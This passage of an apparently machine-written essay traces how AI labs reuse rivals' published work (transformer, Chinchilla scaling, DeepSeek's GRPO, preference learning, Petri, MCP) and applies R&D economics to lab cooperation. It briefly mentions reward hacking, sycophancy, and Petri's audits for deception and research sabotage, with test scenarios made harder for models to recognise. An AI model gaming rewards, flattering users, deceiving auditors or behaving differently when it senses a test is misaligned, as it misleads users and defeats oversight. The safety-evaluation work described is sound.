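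OpenAI's own contribution was how it trained the transformer. Google's team had trained it for particular tasks, mainly translation. OpenAI first trained its model to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly retrained it on labelled examples for each task. The model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points in choosing the right ending for a short story. Other researchers had tried the same two steps with recurrent networks, but Radford and colleagues thought those networks could use only a short stretch of the preceding text.

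The harm to Google became obvious four years later. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 caught Google, which had led AI research for years, off guard, according to *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Brin has since said that Google "for sure messed up". He thought that the company had invested too little after the transformer paper and had been too scared to offer the public a chatbot that might "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

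Brin was speaking with hindsight, but the dates support him. Google had the transformer a year before OpenAI used it and five years before ChatGPT. Google also kept advantages that competitors couldn't get from a paper, including its custom chips and data centres, which Brin now counts among its strengths. By November 2025 analysts were praising its Gemini 3 model, and the following month OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

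Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left Google to run a startup, Character.AI, and Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion to bring him back with a team of his researchers. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Anyone could read the paper for free, so Google was presumably paying for the work he might do next.

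### A planning rule: DeepMind's Chinchilla

A company planning a training run has to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more text. A larger model has more weights, which researchers also call parameters, and each one adds to the cost of processing every token. A common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

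In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text. Under this rule, a company with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built ever larger models, including DeepMind's Gopher, but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

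*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), corrected the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. In practice, this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

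OpenAI's rule was wrong partly because of how its researchers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. Developers normally reduce it gradually so that it is lowest at the end of training. The researchers used one schedule for all their runs and took results from partway through to estimate how shorter runs would perform. The learning rate was still too high at that point, so the results looked worse than those of a properly planned short run. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

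To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on roughly Gopher's budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The simple estimate gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.04 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ operations

A simpler estimate puts Chinchilla's training compute 17 percent higher than Gopher's. DeepMind counted the operations in more detail, arrived at 5.76 × 10²³ operations for Gopher, and treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it was smaller. DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare, but Chinchilla did better on most tests.

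#### Meta's LLaMA models

DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights, but it published the rule and explained how it had derived it. Eleven months later, in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) presented a family of Meta models and wrote that the Chinchilla rule had inspired their training approach. The largest LLaMA model followed the rule closely, while the smallest deliberately departed from it.

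| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| Largest LLaMA | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 |
| Smallest LLaMA | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ | 149 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1,875 |

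The largest LLaMA scored higher than Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests for which Meta had both models' scores. It was a few points behind on MMLU, possibly because Meta used only public data and had far fewer books. Meta had also borrowed from other competitors. Its team said it took one change to the transformer from OpenAI's GPT-3, one from Google's PaLM, and one from GPT-Neo, an open model by EleutherAI. Shazeer had introduced the change taken from PaLM.

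DeepMind lost most of its lead within a year. Meta then gave the LLaMA weights to researchers, who could study a model about as good as Chinchilla without DeepMind's help.

#### Why developers now use far more text

DeepMind's rule minimises the cost of training, but a company with millions of users also pays each time the model answers. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall. The rule recommends about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

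Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running a model to DeepMind's formulas in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the original rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and saw quality continue to improve up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Meta went far in this direction with Llama 3. It trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, where the rule would have suggested roughly 200 billion, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

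Google adopted the same practice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. It also gives a newer reason for using so much text, which is that a small model with long training can be the best use of the whole budget if a company plans to let the model attempt each problem many times. Google may have adopted this practice independently, but Meta had published the argument and the evidence a year before Gemma appeared.

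By November 2026, DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter was far below normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 models whose developers had published both token and parameter counts. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. The sample leaves out models whose developers keep these numbers secret, so it may not reflect the most capable models. Researchers still use DeepMind's planning method. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict how a larger one will perform. The November 2026 paper does this too.

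### A training method: DeepSeek's group scoring

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. The company said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the training recipe. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), along with model weights that anyone could download.

DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the correct one. In programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. An answer also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its conclusion. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

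$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write such an answer again if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the first and last are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer is correct, its advantage rises to +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

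DeepSeek calls the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It is a simpler version of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power. Like PPO, it limits how much a single update can change the model.

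DeepSeek published its scoring method, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it did not get the method from that announcement. The announcement may still have helped DeepSeek by showing that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth paying for.

#### Results and training stages

The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its responses became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

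DeepSeek fixed this in the finished R1 by adding training stages. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied GRPO again with a reward for staying in one language, and then selected good answers for another round of ordinary training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, reports that this round used about 800,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general conversation. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and outperformed 96.3 percent of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

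#### Who adopted it

Other Chinese companies were the quickest to use GRPO. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a modified version called DAPO. Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen3 models that spring. In June, the French company Mistral used a version with some of DAPO's changes for its reasoning model Magistral.

Some of the changes corrected weaknesses in the formula. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation because that step introduced a bias. In the example with one correct answer out of four, the advantages would then be +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Another variant, DAPO, discards questions that the model never answers correctly and allows larger updates.

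DeepSeek lost exclusive use of its method but could read about others' improvements to it for free. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their training to show how much they used DeepSeek's method. OpenAI's secrecy delayed publication of such a method by only about four months. Rivals could also benefit from R1 through distillation, although this uses a model's outputs rather than a published finding.

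### Preference learning spreads to rival chatbots

Preference learning took longer to reach commercial products. OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint experiment with games and simulated robots in 2017, but OpenAI did not use the method on a large scale for a commercial language model until early 2022, with InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

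Competitors also adopted the 2017 paper's method of training models on human preferences. Anthropic published its own version in April 2022. Several of its staff had worked on preference learning at OpenAI. DeepMind used the method for a research chatbot called Sparrow that September. In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons and released the weights. The paper explained the basic idea, but companies still needed capable language models and a lot of paid human judgment to turn it into a product.

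DeepSeek used the method in the final stage of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Christiano and colleagues for preference learning and OpenAI's InstructGPT team for combining the method with training on examples. But DeepSeek replaced the human judges with its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times. The company randomised the order of the answers in case the model favoured the first one, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of these pairs, and another for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

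The idea of having a model judge answers comes partly from Anthropic. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a short list of written principles. The model first criticises its own answers and rewrites them to follow the principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then chooses between pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human judgments about harmful content.

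Google researchers tested this kind of AI feedback in 2023 and found that it worked about as well as human feedback on summaries and dialogue. DeepSeek credited Constitutional AI by name in its December 2024 report on V3. Anthropic had invested in the method to make its models safer and more consistent, and two competitors gained a cheaper alternative to human feedback. Anthropic does not seem to have lost anything commercially, since rivals could write their own principles and Claude could remain different from their models.

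### Does publishing safety research also speed up capabilities?

Christiano, Amodei and several of their co-authors worked on preference learning to get AI systems to do what people intend. The method also helped make chatbots a large business. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in 2022 that safety researchers should avoid work that also improves general capabilities, because faster progress leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Preference learning is the usual test case for this concern.

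The critics' best argument is that a safety method can speed up the whole field by making models easier to sell, even if it teaches them nothing new. Language models before InstructGPT could already write well, but they often ignored instructions or produced something offensive. Brin said Google hesitated because it was afraid of chatbots that would say foolish things. Preference learning reduced these problems enough for OpenAI to sell a chatbot to the public, and ChatGPT's success led companies to spend far more on AI.

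DeepSeek also adapted the training process for R1-Zero. It kept the basic setup of preference learning but replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers, which made the model much better at mathematics. However, reinforcement learning is older than preference learning, and OpenAI had developed PPO for games and robots, so companies could probably have built reasoning models without the safety research, though perhaps later.

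Christiano gave the main reply in a 2023 essay. He thought that preference learning had sped up AI somewhat, but that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. Holding back the method might only have delayed people's discovery of what the models could do and made it more sudden. He also considered the method a necessary first step, because researchers could hardly study how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors before they could train a model on ordinary human judgments.

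DeepSeek's results somewhat support the view that preference learning changes a model's behavior more than its capabilities. DeepSeek added preference rewards in the final stage of R1's training and measured the model before and after that stage.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a judge prefers the model's answers | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | The same, on harder requests | 75.6 | 92.3 |
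| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.0 | 90.8 |

Judges liked the model's answers much more, but it hardly improved at mathematics or science. Its Codeforces rating did rise, from 1,746 to 2,029. These results don't isolate the effect of preference rewards, because the stage also included more training on reasoning, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, one of the problems on the 2016 list.

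On balance, the critics seem right that preference learning sped up AI progress, mostly by making AI profitable. The effect of publishing the method is less certain. OpenAI helped invent it and built the first successful product with it, so OpenAI would not have needed the paper. Publication probably mattered more to companies trying to catch up. It also made it easier for outsiders to examine the method's faults, such as sycophancy.

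### Tools that rivals can share

Some published work is useful to its creator because rivals adopt it. This is partly true of Petri, the auditing tool Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses an auditor model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test, and a judge model to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first ran it on 14 leading models with 111 sets of starting instructions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Anthropic had used it in a collaboration with OpenAI before the release.

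The UK AI Security Institute is the best-documented outside user of Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models. According to Anthropic, the institute built tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri, and later made the tool a major part of how it checks whether models might sabotage AI research. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. There is much less evidence that OpenAI or Google uses Petri when deciding whether to release a model.

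Rivals had reason to hesitate to use the AI test tool Petri while Anthropic developed it, because Anthropic was supplying the test used to compare its own models with other companies' models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Anthropic wanted the results to look neutral and credible across the industry. It lost control of the tool, but more companies may now accept the results.

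#### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic had already done something similar with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to databases, calendars and other software. Without a standard, developers must write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI product with an outside program, so five products and 200 programs would need 1,000 connections. A standard reduces that to 205, one for each product and program.

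MCP is commercial infrastructure more than safety research. Anthropic loses customers if a rival learns how to train a better model, but if a rival adopts MCP, more software companies have a reason to support it, and their programs then work with Claude too. Holmes similarly argues in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Agree to Develop Agent Standards Together* that agents that automate office work will only work properly if their developers and the makers of business software agree on how to connect them.

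Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. Either company would probably have taken much longer to rebuild its training around a competitor's idea. A year after MCP's release, there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that make a service available through the protocol. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) also reports more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use MCP.

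In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used free software, runs the new foundation. OpenAI (2025) contributed AGENTS.md, a simple format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and Block contributed an agent framework called goose. Google and Microsoft joined as supporters.

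Eight companies each paid $350,000, a small sum for companies of their size, for top-level membership and a say in the foundation's direction, budget and choice of new projects, according to The Stack. The people who maintained MCP before the transfer still make its technical decisions, so the money does not directly buy control of the protocol. Anthropic can therefore no longer change the standard to suit only itself, and OpenAI and Google can depend on it more safely.

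### Do companies still credit their rivals?

Meta's 2023 paper named the source of each important change, which made reuse easy to trace. Clear examples from 2026 are harder to find, particularly in system cards, which mostly cover a model's abilities and risks and include little about its training. Anthropic's interpretability team came close in December 2026, when it cited OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning to help explain the team's new priorities, but it used OpenAI's finding rather than OpenAI's method.

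Outsiders can tell from a company's product that it uses a standard such as MCP, even if the company doesn't acknowledge it, but a reused training method usually isn't visible in the product. A company that doesn't describe its training has no natural place to credit a competitor, so the shortage of credits is poor evidence that companies have stopped borrowing.

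## Why do companies usually choose separate work over joint projects?

AI companies mostly work separately because a research partner would also be a competitor, free to use what it learned in its own products. A company can instead publish a finding and keep control of the related work. Economic theory and the history of a chip-industry consortium suggest that joint work suits research that would reach rivals anyway, such as safety tests and common tools. Even for this research, each company has to trust the others to do their share, and training a model together would require far more trust than running a test together.

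### A model of two competing firms

Economists often start from the model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In it, two equal firms sell the same product, and each can do research that makes the product cheaper to produce. If a firm does *x* units of research, its own cost per item falls by *x* and its rival's falls by *s* × *x*, where the spillover *s* is a share between 0 and 1.

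The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. They always compete on production, but they can choose their research either separately, each for its own profit, or jointly, for the highest combined profit. The amounts of research per firm are

$$x_{\text{separate}} = \frac{m(2-s)}{4.5\,b\gamma-(2-s)(1+s)} \qquad x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{m(1+s)}{4.5\,b\gamma-(1+s)^2}$$

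Here *m* is the initial margin, the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost per item before any research. The slope *b* is how far the price falls for each extra item sold. The parameter γ sets the cost of research. *x* units of research cost γ*x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before.

Suppose the margin is 10, the slope is 1 and γ is 2. With a spillover of 0.2, a firm that chooses its research level separately does 10 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8 × 1.2) ≈ 2.63 units of research. The other figures are calculated the same way.

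| Spillover | Firms choose research | Research per firm | Fall in cost per item | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 2.63 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 1.59 | 1.90 | 7.94 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 1.75 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 3.13 | 5.63 | 10.42 | 17.4 |

Choosing research levels jointly leads firms to do more research only when the spillover is above one half. A firm's research lowers its rival's costs through the spillover, but it also lowers the firm's own costs, which helps it take sales from the rival. At one half, these effects cancel out. Above one half, each firm's research helps the other on balance, and firms that choose separately do too little because they ignore that benefit. Below one half, research hurts the other firm on balance, so firms that choose jointly agree to do less of it, and customers get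 fewer goods at a higher price.

The joint choice is more profitable in both halves of the table. As d'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out, this is true in general because cooperating firms could always pick the amounts they would have picked separately. So the model predicts how cooperation would change the amount of research, but it can't explain why rivals would refuse to cooperate.

The model also uses "joint" narrowly, to mean that the firms agree on their research budgets while each keeps its own laboratory and the spillover stays the same. In a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that cooperation can itself raise the spillover, up to 1 if the firms integrate their laboratories and share everything. In the example above, each firm would then do 4 units of research and earn 20, more than in any row of the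 table. This result favors merging laboratories, so other factors must explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep their research departments separate.

#### Where the assumptions fail for AI companies

The two firms in the model are equal, so each gains as much from the other's research as it gives. A company that is ahead in some area would give away more than it received. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extended the model to firms of different sizes for a similar reason. There are also more than two frontier AI companies, and a pair that worked together could strengthen a third.

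In the economic model, research only makes an existing product cheaper. AI research does that too, but it can also produce an AI system that does things no rival's system can. The first company to offer such a system may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. Askell and colleagues add that an early lead can help a company secure data, hardware and researchers before they become scarce. A company that shares a discovery can therefore lose its lead as well as some of its profit margin.

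The firms in the model also keep their agreements, but in practice a company can't easily tell whether its partner has contributed its best ideas or kept them for its next product. The spillover is also a fixed number in the model, whereas an AI company can raise it by publishing or lower it through secrecy.

Nobody seems to have measured the spillover for AI research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect it to be larger for general research than for work on a particular product, and larger when products are standardised. This suggests that it is high for a published way of testing models and much lower for an unpublished training recipe. If so, cooperation would increase research on tests but might reduce research on training. The difference would also explain why a company might want to cooperate on tests and compete on training.

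### What does a company gain by publishing?

A company that works alone could keep its results secret, yet all the large AI companies publish some of their research. Economists have offered several explanations for why firms pay for science that others can use. An earlier version of *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) lists the main ones, including attracting skilled scientists and building a reputation with investors, customers and regulators.

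Recruitment probably matters a great deal in AI. Researchers who publish can show their work to future employers, so a company that forbids publishing may have to pay more or lose candidates. This is an inference from how the labour market works, but it fits the very large sums companies have paid for well-known researchers. A good safety paper can also help persuade a regulator or a cautious business customer that a company is competent.

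Publishing can also influence what the rest of the industry uses, as it did with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. A company that invented a widely used safety test could have similar influence, since rivals would have to report results on a test that the company understands better than they do.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's own research also helps it understand and use other people's, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Meta could apply DeepMind's rule for planning training runs within a year of its publication partly because it already employed people who trained large models. A company without such a team could have got little from the same paper.

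Doing its own research helps a company understand and use research done elsewhere, an ability called absorptive capacity. This is a reason not to leave research to a joint laboratory. If a company closed its own interpretability team and relied on a shared one, it might soon have nobody who could apply the results to its own models. Absorptive capacity is a weaker explanation for why companies publish, though publishing helps somewhat because outside researchers are more willing to discuss unfinished work with people who can talk about their own.

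#### How firms respond when rivals use their research

These benefits have to outweigh the harm of helping competitors. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that American firms between 1980 and 2015 produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

The 2020 version describes a sample of 3,807 listed manufacturers with at least one patent and reported research spending. The researchers matched these firms to about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents. They counted a citation from a firm's patent to its own paper as internal use, and a citation from another firm's patent as a spillover to a rival, which they weighted more heavily the more the two firms' markets overlapped.

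They then compared each firm with itself over time. A firm and its rivals may both become more active because their field has become promising, which would hide any discouraging effect. To get around this, the researchers also estimated the effect using differences in state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some rivals than for others. By that estimate, a firm published about 1.4 percent fewer papers when citations from rivals rose 10 percent. Roughly two internal citations offset three from rivals.

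Rivals' use of corporate science also grew faster than internal use. The rate at which rivals' patents cited it rose by about 350 percent over the period, compared with 150 percent for firms' own patents. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), the two rates were equal in 1990, but the rivals' rate was twice as high by 2015. The number of papers firms published per dollar of sales fell by about 60 percent. Arora and colleagues calculate that the changes in use could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in publishing.

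They do not claim to have proved that one caused the other. Patents are also an incomplete record of who used a paper, and probably a worse one for AI than for chemistry, because an AI company can use a training method without patenting anything. The sample ends in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and includes software companies only if they happened to be classified under another industry. Still, the result fits Google's experience with the transformer.

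Xerox had a similar experience in the 1970s, when its Palo Alto research centre produced ideas that Apple and Microsoft turned into products. But the centre also produced the laser printer, and Arora and colleagues note that inventions close to Xerox's main business repaid the company's investment despite the losses to others. A company can tolerate a lot of copying if it makes enough use of its own research. OpenAI benefited from its work on preference learning in the same way.

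### Five factors that favour cooperation

Publishing requires no trust, because a company decides what to reveal and expects nothing definite in return. In a joint project, each company's gain depends on what the other does. Askell and colleagues model this kind of situation as a simple game in which two companies each choose to cooperate or defect. In their game, cooperating means investing enough in safety, but the same reasoning applies to a joint project if cooperating means contributing honestly and defecting means holding back.

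Let *p* be the chance, in one company's view, that the other will cooperate. It is then worth cooperating if

$$pA + (1-p)B > pC + (1-p)D$$

where *A* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *B* if it cooperates alone, *C* if only the other cooperates, and *D* if neither does. Each of the five quantities corresponds to a factor:

- **High trust:** the company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (*p* is high).
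- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate (*A* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the other doesn't (*B* is not far below zero).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by holding back while the other contributes (*C* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if neither cooperates (*D* is low).

A joint safety test does fairly well on most of these counts. Exposure is limited, because a company can let a rival query its model without revealing the weights or its training methods. A company that let others test its models but got no useful findings back would lose some time and perhaps be embarrassed. Companies also gain little by holding back, since a half-hearted test of a rival's model yields few secrets. And if a serious fault goes unnoticed, an accident could damage the whole industry.

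Felstead quotes a 2023 European regulation, according to which joint research is most likely to bring progress if the partners have complementary skills or assets. Frontier AI companies employ similar people and use similar methods, so in most research they can offer each other little that they couldn't develop themselves. Testing is an exception, because each company has habits and blind spots from working with its own models, and a rival doesn't share all of them.

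A joint training run is much less attractive to companies. Each company would have to bring its data, its code and its knowledge of what had failed, and couldn't take that knowledge back if the partnership ended. A partner could withhold its best methods, learn the other's, and use both in its own next model. A company also loses little by staying out, because it still has its own models to sell.

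Some invented payoffs show how much this matters:

| Outcome for one company | Joint safety test | Joint training run |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*A*) | 4 | 10 |
| It cooperates alone (*B*) | −1 | −8 |
| Only the other cooperates (*C*) | 3 | 8 |
| Neither cooperates (*D*) | 0 | 0 |
| Trust needed (*p*) | Above 50% | Above 80% |

The training run has the larger reward for mutual cooperation, but it requires much more trust. If the gain from holding back rose from 8 to 12, no amount of trust would be enough, because the company would do better by holding back no matter what it expected its partner to do.

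Companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A company that cheats once can expect its partner to stop cooperating. Askell and colleagues also expect trust to grow as each side responds to the other's good behaviour, though distrust can grow in the same way. Two companies can run a small test together and, if it goes well, try a larger one. But a frontier training run is harder to break into small steps, and by the time one partner discovers that the other held back, it has already revealed its own methods.

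Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading companies are close together, because a small advantage can then change who is ahead. This is unfortunate because close competitors also have the most comparable models to test. A company far ahead could share more with less risk to its lead, but it would have less to learn.

### Practical obstacles

Company staff have said little in public about why they don't run more joint projects, so most of what follows is inference from how the companies behave.

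Secrecy is the obstacle with the clearest evidence. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet even though it was already selling the model, and a company that keeps that secret is unlikely to show a rival its training code. Even research that doesn't seem commercial can require such details. Two teams comparing the features inside their best models would need access to each other's weights, or at least to recordings of the models' internal activity.

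Sharing also creates security risks. Companies try to limit the number of people and machines with access to a model's weights. Giving a partner's researchers access would add to both, and the owner would have little control over how well the partner protected its computers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a small open model, as the joint work on circuit tracing did.

Credit is harder to divide in a joint project. If researchers at two companies discover something together, both companies will want to announce it, and neither can use the discovery to show recruits or investors that it is ahead. A paper with 41 authors does less for each author's career than a paper with four. Credit probably matters less for position papers, where a long list of names from different companies makes the recommendations more persuasive.

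Joint work is usually slower too. Both companies' lawyers and managers have to agree on what each side may see, and later on what they may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic organised their 2025 tests quickly, but reportedly gave up on a formal contract the following year. Frontier models go out of date within months, which can happen before a long negotiation ends. Uncertainty about what competitors may legally agree on adds to the delay.

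#### Hostility between leaders

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have accused each other of dishonesty. After OpenAI signed its military deal in early 2026, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's employees in a memo, which later leaked, that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quotes Amodei as also calling many of Sam Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had recently called an Anthropic Super Bowl campaign "clearly dishonest". At a summit in India, the two men declined to hold hands for a group photo with the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

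Hostility lowers trust, one of the five factors. A chief executive who thinks a rival lies about safety has reason to doubt its reported test results. Askell and colleagues mention that enmity also makes losing to that rival seem worse, which gives a company more to lose by helping it. Felstead hopes that collaboration can in turn reduce hostility.

Despite the quarrel, the two companies began working on safety with Google later that year. Bad relations between leaders seem to make cooperation slower and more fragile, but they have not prevented it. The companies would still have incentives to keep research secret even if Altman and Amodei were close friends.

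### Isn't safety knowledge a public good?

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is a fairly good example. If Google DeepMind learns how to prevent a dangerous fault, Anthropic can use the same method without making it any less available to Google. One could therefore argue that companies should produce this knowledge jointly, because each will spend too little on it if it counts only its own benefit.

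Suppose a safety method would cost $20 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of five companies. No company would develop it alone, although it would be worth $50 million to the five combined. If each paid $4 million, each would come out $6 million ahead. But a company that refused to pay while the other four went ahead would gain the full $10 million, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

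This objection is right about the amount of research. In the two-firm model with a spillover of 0.8, research rose from 1.75 to 3.13 when the firms chose it jointly. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also find that, when spillovers are large, even the joint amount is below what would be best for society.

AI companies don't necessarily need a joint laboratory to benefit from each other's research. Suppose a method is worth $30 million to one of five companies, more than it costs to develop, because it also improves that company's product. That company will develop the method alone, and if it publishes, the other four will benefit at little cost. Preference learning roughly fits this pattern. A single joint laboratory would also mean fewer independent checks on each result.

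Companies left to themselves will probably underfund research that protects everyone but does little for any one company's product. Examples may include tests for rare disasters and studies of accidents that have not happened yet. Publication can't help when the research hasn't been done. Such research is the strongest case for joint funding, although the money could go to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Felstead describes as supporting independent research, already works in a similar way.

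In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang explain that economists distinguish between firms that pool their results and firms that also commit to a budget. In the usual models, a joint venture whose members each choose how much to contribute produces the smallest amount of useful research of any standard arrangement, because each member relies on the others to contribute. A joint venture with committed funding produces the most. An agreement to share safety research could therefore reduce the amount of it, unless the companies also agreed on what each would pay.

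Somebody has to enforce such an agreement. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes from other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice between their owners, and people generally regard it as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. One likely reason is that a government regulator oversees the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties.

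### The SEMATECH comparison

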